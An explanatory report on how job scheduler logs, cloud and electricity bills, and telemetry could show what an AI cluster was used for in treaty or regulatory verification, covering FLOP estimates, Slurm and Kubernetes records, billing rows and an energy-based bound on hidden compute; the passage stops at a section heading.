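# Job scheduler logs, billing records and telemetry as evidence of what an AI cluster was used for

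## Which records does an AI cluster keep, and what would it mean to prove a purpose?

An AI cluster is a group of specialized processors, often thousands of them, joined by a fast network so that they can work on one problem together. Most are graphics chips, or GPUs. Even without inspections, running a cluster produces many records, such as logs of who used which chips, bills, sensor readings and saved copies of models. People who work on AI governance are interested in these records because most proposals to limit large-scale AI start from self-reporting. The cluster's operator (the company or state body that runs it) files a formal declaration of its chips and what it used them for. An inspector from a treaty organization, a regulator or an audit firm then checks the declaration.

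Sometimes the check will find more computing than the operator declared. Suppose an operator with 10,000 chips declares that 4,000 of them spent sixty days training an approved model while the other 6,000 sat idle, but the site drew about as much power as 10,000 busy chips would. The operator says it moved the 6,000 to other work, such as answering customers' queries, and never updated the declaration. This could easily be true, since companies often shift chips between projects, but an operator that had used the 6,000 to train a forbidden model would say the same thing. The operator offers its logs and bills as proof, and the inspector has to judge how well they support its explanation.

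No treaty of this kind is in force, but a proposed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let countries keep running existing AI services on supervised chips. A suspected operator could then say "I'm only using these chips for inference", a defense quoted from the *Summary* of the verification problem by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building powerful AI. Inference means running a finished model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that covert violators might have only small secret data centers, and would want time on declared, monitored clusters because those hold so much of the computing power.

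Outsiders can't determine what an AI cluster was used for by watching it from a distance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellite images can even distinguish AI data centers from other ones. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that one state has no reliable way to learn in detail what another state's computers are doing. They regard the difficulty of making credible claims about computations as the central problem of the field. The operator therefore has to cooperate, and its records are the most readily available evidence it can offer.

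### Jobs, training and inference

On a shared cluster, a program called the scheduler queues requests for chips and assigns the chips. A job is one such request, granted for a period. It might train a model for a month or reserve eight chips that an engineer then leaves idle. Usage is usually counted in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip reserved for one hour, whether or not the chip was busy.

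An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The chips repeatedly run text or other data forward through the model, measure the error in the output, work backward to find how each parameter contributed to it, and adjust the parameters slightly. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that already works, usually with far less data. Inference only runs data forward through the model and doesn't change the parameters. Data-center GPUs also do a lot of non-AI work, such as scientific simulation. The three workload classes that matter here are training (including fine-tuning), inference and non-AI computing.

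### What the cluster writes down

The scheduler's job history records which account requested each job, how many chips the job got, and when it started and ended. Operators keep this history to share chips fairly and charge the right department.

A cloud company that rents out chips bills its customers, and a utility bills the site for its power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the chip-hour the industry's standard billing metric, so a cloud invoice often records the same quantity as the scheduler. Unlike the other records, a bill normally also appears in a second party's books. An operator that uses its own chips may have no invoice for computing, only an electricity bill.

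Telemetry is a stream of readings of the chips' power draw, temperature, memory use and utilization. Monitoring software collects it at short intervals, mainly so that technicians can spot failing or wasted hardware. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), the main weakness of these readings as evidence is that the operator controls the software that collects them.

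Checkpoints are copies of a model that training software saves periodically, the last of which is the finished model. They limit the work lost in a crash to hours instead of weeks.

Regulators could soon use most of these records. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits in which cloud providers compile allocation logs, billing records and, where available, telemetry to show how much computing each customer received. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium, meaning a sophisticated actor could still get around it, and acknowledge that operators could in principle falsify the records.

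### Four questions inside "what was it for?"

An inspector who asks what the 6,000 chips were for is asking several things at once, and they get harder in this order:

1. Who held which chips, and when?
2. Which class of workload ran on them?
3. Which model, code and data did the work involve?
4. Why did anyone run it: for whom, and to what end?

| Question | Records that speak to it | What stays open |
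|---|---|---|
| Who held the chips, and when | Scheduler history; cloud invoices for rented chips | Whether the chips were busy, and who was behind the account |
| Workload class | Telemetry, chiefly; a checkpoint indicates that somebody trained something | Whether the operator disguised the pattern |
| Model, code and data | Checkpoints for the model; sometimes the command stored with a job | Most of what concerns the data |
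| Why | None directly | Nearly everything |

The electricity bill covers the whole site, so it doesn't show which users or workloads consumed the power, but it does set an upper bound on how much computing can have happened.

The telemetry row needs the biggest qualification, because an operator with something to hide can influence the readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) accounts for this by including 59 adversarial workloads, disguised as inference or non-AI work, among its 93 training workloads.

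An inspector may need to know a workload's purpose as well as its class, because some duties under the European Union's AI Act depend on how much computing went into a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), if a developer has a model write synthetic training examples and keeps them private, the computing used to write them counts toward the new model's training total, including the computing for examples the developer discarded. That work is inference by class. An exploratory training experiment that only taught the engineers something doesn't count, though it is training by class. An operator could therefore prove that its chips were running inference and still have understated the computing behind a regulated model.

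Purpose also depends on more than what the chips do. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of a state that wants to show that its civilian computers are doing civilian, not military, work. A model might answer similar questions for a hospital and an army and leave nearly identical logs. The closest thing to a motive in ordinary operating records is a project name that a user typed into a form. To learn more, an inspector has to turn to contracts, correspondence and people. Three of the six verification approaches that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

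Most verification research sensibly sets an easier goal than proving motive. Baker and colleagues start from declarations and want an inspector to establish that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, and that the known clusters did no other large work. They also want assurance that no hidden clusters exist, which logs from known sites can't give. If the operator can show which model the 6,000 chips were serving, and that serving it used about as much chip time as the gap contains (the idea behind compute accounting), then little chip time is left for a forbidden training run, which is as close as records can come to proving a purpose in most disputes.

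### Authentic, accurate, complete

Operators tend to describe the records they offer as "genuine", a word that conflates three properties. A record is authentic if nobody has changed it since it was created, accurate if what it states was true, and complete if nothing is missing.

If a user labels a job "customer inference" but uses it to train a model, the scheduler stores the label as typed. As long as nobody alters the entry, it is authentic but false. If an engineer loses a month of logs to a disk failure and rebuilds them correctly from memory, the backfilled log is accurate. It is not authentic if the operator presents it as the original, because the engineer wrote the entries after the dates they carry. A job history can also be incomplete even when every entry is true and unaltered, for example if it lacks the three weeks that the inspector cares about.

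Proving that a file is unaltered therefore doesn't prove that its contents are correct or complete. Baker and colleagues ask whether declarations are "correct and complete". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording all the data that flows into and out of a cluster, similarly separates correctness from comprehensiveness, and treats compliance with the rules as a separate question.

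Completeness is hard to check because an inspector cannot examine a missing entry. The check therefore has to use something outside the record, usually an independent count of the chips multiplied by the hours in the period. The entries must add up to that total. Completeness also depends on whose activity is at issue. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a customer trying to stay under a limit could spread its work over several cloud companies. Each company's records would then be complete for that company, but none would show the customer's total.

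Gaps in the records matter even for methods that don't trust the operator's own sensors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped an external sensor around a chip's power supply and trained a detector to recognize permitted, declared work and flag everything else. The method worked very well in tests, but Kimpson warns that incomplete or corrupt recordings of the declared work can undermine it.

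### From chip time to operations

Logs and invoices are in chip-hours. Many rules about AI are in operations, specifically floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications of the kind that make up nearly all of a model's arithmetic. The conversion is one line:

operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak rate × achieved utilization

Multiplying by 3,600 converts hours to seconds. The peak rate is the most operations per second the chip can do in theory, and achieved utilization is the fraction of that rate the work reached. The European Commission gives the same formula with time already in seconds and applies it to a published language model, whose developer reported 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilization of 50 percent, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. If the number of chips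 changed during the work, one applies the formula to each period and adds the results. A job history is well suited to this.

Every term has some give in it:

- *Chips and hours.* A job holds its chips while it loads data, restarts after a failure or waits for somebody to notice that it has crashed. Occupied time is an upper limit on working time.
- *Peak rate.* This depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. An H100 does roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers behind the 989 trillion figure. The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so a record that omits the number format leaves a factor of two unresolved.
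- *Achieved utilization.* This is the worst of them. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the programmers' skill, with about 50 percent common in training.

The word "utilization" is also ambiguous. The "GPU utilization" figure on an ordinary monitoring screen is the share of time the chip was doing anything at all, so it can read 100 percent while the chip runs at a small fraction of its peak. Even utilization measured against that peak has two versions, because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later. Two honest engineers could report different figures for the same run, depending on whether they count all the work the hardware did or only the operations the model strictly needed. The Commission lets developers leave out the repeated operations.

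When nobody measured utilization, Avellar and Grunewald would use billed chip-hours and an assumed default utilization rate, or work backward from power consumption. The choice of default strongly affects the estimate. In the dispute over the 6,000 chips, sixty days is 8.64 million GPU-hours. If the chips are H100s, the gap amounts to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 50 percent of peak and about 9 × 10²⁴ at 30 percent.

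Those two figures fall on either side of a legal threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its developer, once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Whether the unexplained chip time could hide such a model therefore depends on how many operations the chips performed, which neither the scheduler nor the invoice records. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent. For a run at the threshold, that margin is about 1.7 million H100-hours, or some 2,300 chips working for a month.

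Knowing which model an operator claims to have trained makes it easier to check what the chips were used for. For the large language models in common use, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of training text, and the Commission accepts that estimate as an alternative to counting chip time. If the operator claims that the 6,000 chips trained a small model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the training would have needed about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, around 4 percent of what the chips could have done at half their peak. Either the chips ran at only 2 percent of peak for two months, or they were also doing something else.

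*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement mechanisms, notes that a rule can cap processing speed, in operations per second, instead of total operations. To check a speed cap, an inspector mostly needs to know how many chips somebody held at a given moment. Checking a cap on total operations requires the whole history, so weeks missing from the records are much more damaging.

Total computing is also a crude measure of danger. Scher and Thiergart use the size of a training run as a proxy for risk, but they expect it to become insufficient because better algorithms will get dangerous results from less computing and some of the danger will come from work done on models after their main training. Another complaint, made in Brussels, is that the threshold is out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that it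 dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Raising the threshold would make the records easier to use, since only enormous gaps in them would matter. If regulators instead had to catch runs a tenth the size, the 6,000 chips could finish one in about four days, so a log would have to account for the chips almost day by day.

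## What does a scheduler's job history show about past work?

The scheduler's job history is the closest thing to a day-by-day account of how the chips were used. An entry's value as evidence depends on the source of each part. The scheduler generates some parts itself, such as which servers it assigned and when it took them back, while others are only text that a user typed.

### One Slurm record, field by field

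Slurm is an open-source scheduler common on supercomputers and AI clusters. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for the command that prints Slurm's job records, defines more than a hundred fields (SchedMD is the company that develops Slurm). About ten matter in a dispute over past use:

| Field | What it holds | Measured or typed? |
|---|---|---|
| User | The login that submitted the job | Measured |
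| Account | The project or department to charge | Typed, though Slurm can reject accounts the user doesn't belong to |
| Partition | The named group of servers the job ran in | Typed, or a default |
| Nodes and chips | The servers and other resources the job received | Measured |
| Submit, start and end times | When the job joined the queue, began and stopped | Measured |
| State | How the job ended: completed, failed, cancelled, timed out | Measured |
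| Exit code | A number that the job's script returns when it stops | Set by the user's own program |
| Job name | A label | Typed |
| Comment | Free text | Typed, and editable afterward |
| Submit command | The full command that launched the job | Captured automatically, but a person wrote it |

An inspector can add up the measured fields without relying on any label. If the 6,000 disputed chips are in 750 eight-chip servers, the entries for those servers should total the full 8.64 million GPU-hours, minus any time the servers were unallocated or under repair.

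The sum can be wrong even if no one has been dishonest. Slurm treats GPUs as a "generic resource", and if administrators configured that resource as one that jobs don't use up, the allocation prints as zero. The output also depends on the query, so an inspector should ask for both. By default the command covers only the period since midnight on one cluster, and an ordinary user sees only their own jobs. If a job ran, failed and went back into the queue, only the latest run appears, with a new submit time, unless the query includes the option to show duplicates.

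The database can also list jobs as running after the cluster has lost track of them. SchedMD's manual page for the administrators' tool *sacctmgr* describes a built-in repair that sets the end time of such jobs to the latest of the submit, eligible and start times. For a job that ran, that would normally be the start time, so a run that held a thousand chips for a month could enter the history with a duration of zero.

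The work in a job with the state "Completed" may not have succeeded. The state means only that every process stopped with an exit code of zero, and the user's script usually determines that code.

The submit command is more useful than the job name because it shows which script the user launched and with what options. The script itself would be even more useful because it lists the programs that the job started. Slurm keeps the script, the job's software settings and the comment only if an administrator has switched on storage for each one. It can also run without storing any job information. According to the accounting guide that Debian distributes with Slurm, the scheduler drops records if the database stays unreachable for too long, so a gap in the history may have an innocent cause. An operator who blames a gap on an outage should be able to show other evidence of the outage.

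### The same history on Kubernetes

Many companies run AI clusters on Kubernetes instead, a system that starts and supervises software in containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs). Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers placed together on a server. Kubernetes was developed mainly to keep services running, not to charge departments for batch jobs, and it has no built-in equivalent of Slurm's accounting database. An operator that wants a long history has to collect it with other tools.

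*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the data Alibaba collects on ASI, a Kubernetes cluster with 155,410 GPUs. Each job consists of tasks, and each task runs as one or more pods, so a big training run can appear as hundreds of pod entries. An inspector has to regroup these entries to see that the pods worked together. Monitoring software supplies the times and resource figures, while users supply the model type and the job type (training, online inference for waiting customers, bulk offline inference, or development).

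An entry of this kind doesn't prove that anything ran. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, examined 40.1 million execution records from the same cluster and found that 52.7 percent never became ready, meaning the container never finished starting up. Because the figure counts records rather than chip time, it doesn't show that half the cluster was idle. But an operator can't count a pod as eight chips' worth of inference just because eight chips were assigned to it.

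### What outsiders have learned from published histories

Companies and universities sometimes publish anonymized job histories, called traces, so that researchers can design better schedulers. They are the best public evidence of what honest records look like. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of Shanghai AI Laboratory's own "Acme" data center, compares its trace with three earlier ones, and Li and colleagues add Alibaba's newest:

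| Trace | Period | GPUs | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philly (Microsoft) | 3 months, 2017 | 2,490 | 113,000 |
| Helios (SenseTime) | 6 months, 2020 | 6,416 | 3.36 million |
| PAI (Alibaba) | 2 months, 2020 | 6,742 | 1.26 million |
| Acme (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 6 months, 2023 | 4,704 | 1.09 million |
| ASI (Alibaba) | 6 months, 2025 | 155,410 | 14 million |

The first three are now mostly of historical interest. They predate the boom in large language models, and their average job requested between 0.7 and 3.7 GPUs. Single-GPU jobs used more than 68 percent of the GPU time in PAI, but less than 2 percent in Acme three years later. Any language-model project would look abnormal against a 2020 baseline. Even the ASI trace excludes the pretraining of the largest models, which an inspector would care about most and which typically happens on dedicated clusters.

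MIT's SuperCloud trace is also useful because it includes the power drawn by individual jobs. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) used the trace to model how batch jobs contribute to an AI data center's power demand.

Researchers have relied heavily on labels to sort jobs into classes. The Shanghai team used the division a job came from and details such as its name, and left some jobs unclassified. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), which covers 756 GPUs on an academic cluster over 31 days, separated training, serving and batch inference by searching job metadata for keywords. Alibaba relied on what users had entered. Those users had little reason to mislead a scheduler, so labels may work well on their logs and still fail on a log that an operator offers in its own defense.

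The numbers in a job history can also be used to estimate power draw. Li (2026), an outside researcher at Louisiana State University, had no power-meter data from ASI, so *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* used chip allocations, utilization and workload types to estimate that the fleet and its supporting equipment drew about 56 megawatts on average, with a plausible range of 46 to 69. An inspector with meter readings could use the same method to check whether the declared jobs account for the measured power.

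The study also found that a job history can have large gaps even when nobody is hiding anything. Only 47 percent of 77.8 million execution entries matched a record of how long the job had waited in the queue. The match rate jumped around day 108 of 185, after which nearly every GPU-hour matched. One hour was missing, and the status field read "Unknown" for almost every active GPU pod. Li treated the jump as a change in data coverage, not in what the company was doing. In a dispute, a sudden change in the records would look like the start of a secret project, and the operator would need evidence from outside the log to explain it.

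### The pattern of a training run

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, stands out by its size. In one of the two Acme clusters, pretraining made up 3.2 percent of jobs but used 94 percent of GPU time. Evaluation jobs, which test saved versions of the model during training, made up 92.9 percent of jobs and used 0.8 percent of GPU time. Pretraining jobs often needed more than 100 GPUs, while evaluation jobs typically needed fewer than four and tended to arrive in batches.

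A training run rarely appears as a single entry. Large models take weeks to train, but fewer than 5 percent of Acme's jobs lasted more than a day, which the Shanghai team blamed on frequent failures. In the failure logs, faults in the links between GPUs stopped jobs 54 times. On average, these jobs had run for about 14 hours and were using 800 GPUs. Infrastructure faults caused 11 percent of failures but accounted for 82 percent of the GPU time that failed jobs had used. After each fault, engineers restarted the job from its last checkpoint. The history of one run is therefore a series of large entries, often of the same size, with short gaps between them.

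Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, show the sequence over a whole project. For about three months, a single Japanese team had exclusive use of 800 H100 chips under Slurm and adapted existing language models for medical work:

- 76.9 percent of jobs ran on a single server, and together they took 1.8 percent of GPU time.
- Jobs on 17 or more servers (at least 136 chips) were 3.3 percent of the total and took 73.3 percent of GPU time.
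- Of the jobs on 17 to 32 servers, 13.6 percent ran for more than a week without a break.

Large jobs appeared steadily from mid-January to early March. From mid-February, jobs on 3 to 16 servers became more common, probably because the team was moving on to fine-tuning. An inspector who found weeks of large jobs gradually giving way to medium ones, with many tiny jobs throughout, would have good reason to suspect model development, whatever the jobs were called.

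Recorded job states are misleading if taken literally. Cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5 percent of GPU time and failed jobs for 0.3 percent. Konishi and colleagues explain that engineers often can't tell in advance how long training should last, so they set a generous limit and stop the job by hand once the model stops improving. A job marked "cancelled" may therefore have produced the finished model.

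Both clusters are small by current standards. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining the Beam model took 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The dispute involves nearly the same number of chips, and sixty days would have been long enough for more than two such runs. The same work would take longer on older H100s, but the comparison gives an idea of what could fit inside the gap.

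### Where inference and simulation look the same

A customer service usually runs as many copies of a finished model, each on a few chips and with no planned end, and the operator adds copies as demand grows. On ASI, for example, the average number of GPUs used by one increasingly popular arrangement for serving language models rose from 1,041 to 3,841 in six months. It is therefore quite plausible that customers took up several thousand chips.

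Job length, daily cycles and priority did little to separate online inference from training in the data Li and colleagues studied. Training and online inference tasks ran for similar lengths of time. Requests for chips rose by day and fell by night for both, so a daily cycle in the job history doesn't show that the jobs served customers. Users gave high priority to 99.6 percent of online inference jobs and 94.1 percent of training jobs, but to only 1.4 percent of bulk offline inference jobs, so priority does distinguish bulk offline inference from the other two.

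Scientific computing is also unevenly distributed. Simakov, White and colleagues (2018), in *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD*, studied supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation between 2011 and 2017. More than half of all jobs typically ran on a single server, while 27 percent of projects used 73 percent of the computing. A few users with enormous jobs therefore don't prove that a cluster was used for AI training. Many centers also cap the length of a job, so researchers split a long simulation into a chain of equal jobs, each continuing from a saved state. In the job history, this chain resembles a training run recovering from failures, but its jobs tend to end at the time limit, while hardware failures happen at irregular times.

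Training and inference are hardest to tell apart in reinforcement learning, a newer way of training. A model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and a training program adjusts the model according to the scores. Generating the attempts is inference. Beam's reinforcement learning took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs, with between 3.9 and 5.4 inference GPUs for each training GPU, so around four-fifths of the chips were running inference throughout the training. The team also resized the training portion, using five configurations, which would weaken the signature of one large, constant allocation.

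The operator of the 6,000 chips might produce thousands of genuine, accurately labeled entries for inference jobs, and the output could still have been used to train a forbidden model on other chips or at another site. The difference between this and serving customers is where the output went, and a job history has no field for that.

Job history shows even less about long allocations. Slurm keeps a separate entry for each step started through its own launch command, but a user with a block of servers can start programs in other ways or run a second scheduler inside the block. One entry for 6,000 chips over sixty days could cover three weeks of customer service followed by five of training, or very little work. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a closely monitored GPU cluster, found that half of all jobs kept less than 5 percent of the GPU's computing units active on average.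 Requested time is also a poor guide. About 80 percent of jobs ran for a significantly different time than requested, and a third hit their limit.

An operator could also hide a big run by splitting it into many modest jobs. The pieces have to run at the same time to work on one model, so the servers and times in the records still help to identify them. An inspector should total the chips held at each moment by each user, each account, and each group of accounts whose jobs start and stop together, instead of looking only for large single jobs.

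### Naming the program behind an unlabeled job

Supercomputing centers have spent years on a similar problem, though without users trying to deceive them: identifying the software that people run but seldom report. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) describes job and file names as unreliable for this, giving the example of "a.out", the default name many compilers give a program.

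One solution is to record what each job launches. The tracking tool XALT logs the software libraries that a job's programs use. XDMoD, a reporting system originally built for independent audits of a US supercomputing program, combines such records with job accounting. Simakov and colleagues compared the location of each launched program with a list of 188 known applications. They labeled jobs "uncategorized" if the program didn't match and "NA" if there was no launch record.

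How well this approach works depends first on coverage. On Blue Waters, a large American research supercomputer, XALT's predecessor gave complete data for 51 percent of computing time in 2014 and 2015 and partial data for another 31 percent, according to the *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (2017). XALT itself, introduced there in November 2015, had covered only 4 percent by the time of the analysis. The analysis relied mainly on a simpler record, the log of the command that started programs across the machine.

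Researchers have also tried to recognize programs by their behavior. Simakov and colleagues report a machine-learning classifier with more than 90 percent accuracy. But a classifier can only learn programs that somebody has already identified, and 80 to 90 percent of the uncategorized jobs turned out to be custom code. *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition* (2021) proposed a lookup table that links patterns in system measurements to known applications. One stated aim was to catch jobs that "deviate from allocation purpose", which is very close to what an inspector wants, but the table can recognize only programs already in it.

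These methods work less well for AI. Most AI jobs launch the same program, the Python interpreter, so the program's name is almost no help in identifying the work. The libraries a job loads are more informative, because some mainly run finished models and others mainly train them, but reinforcement learning uses both kinds. Large laboratories also write their own software, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did for its training system, and the supercomputing centers found custom code the hardest to identify.

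The method that best fits a reassigned cluster comes from Jakobsche and colleagues, who compute a fuzzy hash of each program file. This is a short fingerprint that stays similar when the file changes slightly, for example after an update. If the operator says the 6,000 chips joined an existing customer service, an inspector could check, without reading any code, whether the programs run on those chips have fingerprints similar to those from the servers already running that service. For jobs launched through Python, the fingerprints would have to cover the scripts and libraries as well as the interpreter. The operator would also need to have collected the fingerprints when the jobs ran. At LUMI, the European supercomputer in Finland where the team first deployed the tool, users had to opt in.

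## What do invoices and electricity bills add?

The seller and the buyer each hold a copy of every invoice and have opposite reasons to check it, since the seller loses money if it bills for too few hours and the buyer if it pays for too many. An inspector who doubts the operator's logs can ask the other party for its copy, much as arms inspectors in Iraq turned to foreign suppliers' records.

### A line on a cloud bill

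Cloud companies mostly sell chip time by the server, so a detailed bill is a long list of servers and hours. AWS's *Line item details* is the official guide to the rows on bills from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. A few of its columns would matter in a dispute:

| Column | What it holds | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage account | The account that used the server | AWS |
| Usage type | A code for the region and server type | AWS |
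| Usage amount, start and end | Hours used, and the period they fall in | AWS |
| Resource ID | Which individual server | AWS, if the customer asked for this column |
| Tags | Labels such as a name or project | The customer |

Flexera's *Amazon Web Services (AWS) Bill-Based Data Dimensions* shows that cost-tracking software takes a server's name from one of its tags. Tags are no stronger evidence than job names in the scheduler, since both hold whatever somebody typed. The resource ID is more useful, but Flexera's program includes it in daily data only for the last 31 days, about half the period in dispute.

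If the operator had rented the 6,000 chips as 750 eight-chip servers, the billing rows for sixty days would add up to 1.08 million server-hours. They would prove that the operator's account held the servers and that the provider charged for them. They would also help check the job history, because an accurate one couldn't contain more GPU-hours than the provider supplied. But they wouldn't show what ran, because the operation column would read "RunInstances", AWS's code for running a virtual server, whether the server was training a model, answering customer requests or doing nothing.

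Bills sometimes also cover data moving in and out of the cluster. This could help distinguish a public service from pretraining, because a public service exchanges data with the outside world all day and pretraining mostly doesn't. But AWS leaves the resource ID blank on data-transfer rows, so an inspector can't match the traffic to particular servers. Text also produces little traffic, with a million 500-word answers coming to about three gigabytes. And if the chips were producing material to train a model at another site, that material would leave the cluster just as customers' answers do.

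### When the charge and the use come apart

A company that needs thousands of chips for months will often commit to them in advance, which separates what it pays from what it uses. On AWS, reservation fees have their own rows, and some subscription charges show a usage amount of zero. When a reserved server runs, its hours appear in other rows at a rate of zero. The fee doesn't show that anyone ever started a server, so an inspector measuring use needs to add up the zero-rate hours, which are real use.

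A genuine AWS bill can name a different server size from the one used, because when AWS applies a reservation for one size to a server of another, the row's description gives the reserved size. AWS may also update a finished bill when it grants a credit or refund, so two genuine copies of the same month's bill can differ.

Under a flat-rate contract, the invoice may not list hours. A company that leases a whole cluster for a fixed monthly fee gets the same invoice whether it trained models nonstop or left the chips idle.

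A company's cloud division may charge its research division a transfer price, a figure the finance department sets for bookkeeping. That price may be based on last year's budget instead of actual use. Both divisions also answer to the same management, so an inspector should treat the billing record as another internal log.

An operator that owns its cluster has invoices for the chips, which help an inspector count them, but none for computing time. It may also have invoices it sent to customers. If the 6,000 chips really were answering customers' queries, some of those customers presumably paid, often by the token, and kept copies of their invoices. An inspector could estimate the chip time needed to produce the billed tokens and compare it with the 8.64 million GPU-hours in dispute. Use by free users and the company's own staff would not appear on these invoices, so the comparison would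 work best for a service with mostly paying customers.

### Cloud providers as record keepers

Heim, Fist and colleagues make the most developed proposal for using the seller's records in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argue that companies supplying large amounts of computing should keep records for regulators, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. Providers would organize and retain data they already collect for billing and maintenance, and hand it over when the law requires, but they would not have to investigate anyone.

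Heim and colleagues interviewed providers, read their privacy policies, and then assessed how easily a customer could falsify each kind of data. Customers can fake much of the identity data, such as names, addresses and card details. They would find it "highly difficult or impossible" to alter billing data showing which hardware they had and for how long. Providers normally can't inspect customers' code or data. A provider's records are therefore good evidence of how much computing capacity an account had, weaker evidence of who was behind the account, and almost no evidence of which model the customer ran.

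An inspector can use the billed hours to calculate what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget, the most computing the customer could have used. That computing could have gone to one large training run, several small ones or a public service. Heim and colleagues want providers to record how much computing a customer holds at one time as well as the total, because a developer that split its training among providers to stay under a limit would still need a very large number of chips at once.

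The proposal works best when the customer is the suspect and the provider has no stake in the outcome. If the provider is the suspect, its own records are in doubt, and the independent copies are those held by its customers. Heim and colleagues point out that the most advanced AI work takes place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. They would apply the same duties to a company that uses its own chips, so that no company could avoid them by calling the use internal. Such a company would have to keep records, but an inspector would have no outside copy to compare them with.

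In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records on them. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The proposal carried out part of a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted.

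A newer American rule is easier to check against billing records because it concerns capacity. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said it wanted to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by remotely using data centers in third countries. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know advanced chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number. An H100 counts for about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

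An allocation list or invoice could settle whether a data center passed that threshold. The customer's headquarters is harder to establish because customers can fake the identity data it depends on. The rule also covers a change of use after export, so reassigning chips can itself create a violation. If the operator had moved the 6,000 chips to a Chinese company, the total would have been about eight times the threshold, whatever the company ran on them.

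### Why energy limits computation only loosely

Nearly every operator gets an electricity bill, including those that own their chips. Because each operation uses some energy, an inspector could try to estimate the number of operations by dividing the energy on the bill by the energy per operation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how badly this method fails when the operator is trying to hide something.

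Metered electricity is hard to convert into a number of operations because the energy per operation varies, and it depends on choices by the operator that the meter doesn't record. On an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in tests that multiplied large tables of numbers. The number format accounted for a factor of 13.5, since calculations on shorter numbers use less energy. The values being multiplied accounted for a factor of 1.9, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied data. The data's location in memory made only a 4 percent difference. The chip's voltage, which rises with its clock speed, probably adds another factor of about 1.5, though the researchers couldn't measure it.

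The limit on hidden work follows in a few steps. The total energy used over a period has three parts:

energy = declared operations × their cost + hidden operations × their cost + overhead

Overhead is what the chips would draw without computing. The inspector doesn't know how cheaply the operator ran the declared work, so any total that an expensive but honest run could have reached looks acceptable. A cheating operator can run the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low, and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. Dividing that energy by the lowest cost of a hidden operation gives the most operations it could hide. Expressed as a share of what the chips could do in the period, this is:

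β = h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE₀/(r_cov·C_max)

- β is the largest amount of hidden work that the energy total can't rule out, as a share of C_max.
- C_max is the most operations the chips could do in the period, at their peak rate in the declared number format.
- h is the declared work as a share of C_max.
- r_hi and r_lo are the highest and lowest energy that a declared operation could have cost.
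- r_cov is the lowest energy that a hidden ("covert") operation could cost.
- ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy.

The first term grows with h, so more declared work gives more cover. But hidden work also needs time on the chips, which sets a second limit:

β ≤ (1 − h)γ

Here γ is the chips' peak rate in the hidden work's number format divided by their peak rate in the declared format. On an A100, γ is 2 if the declared work used 16-bit numbers and the hidden work used 8-bit ones. The smaller of the two limits applies. Chips fully busy with declared work have no capacity for hidden work, and chips with almost no declared work have little to disguise it, so the most work can be hidden somewhere between these extremes.

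### What the A100 results mean for a bill

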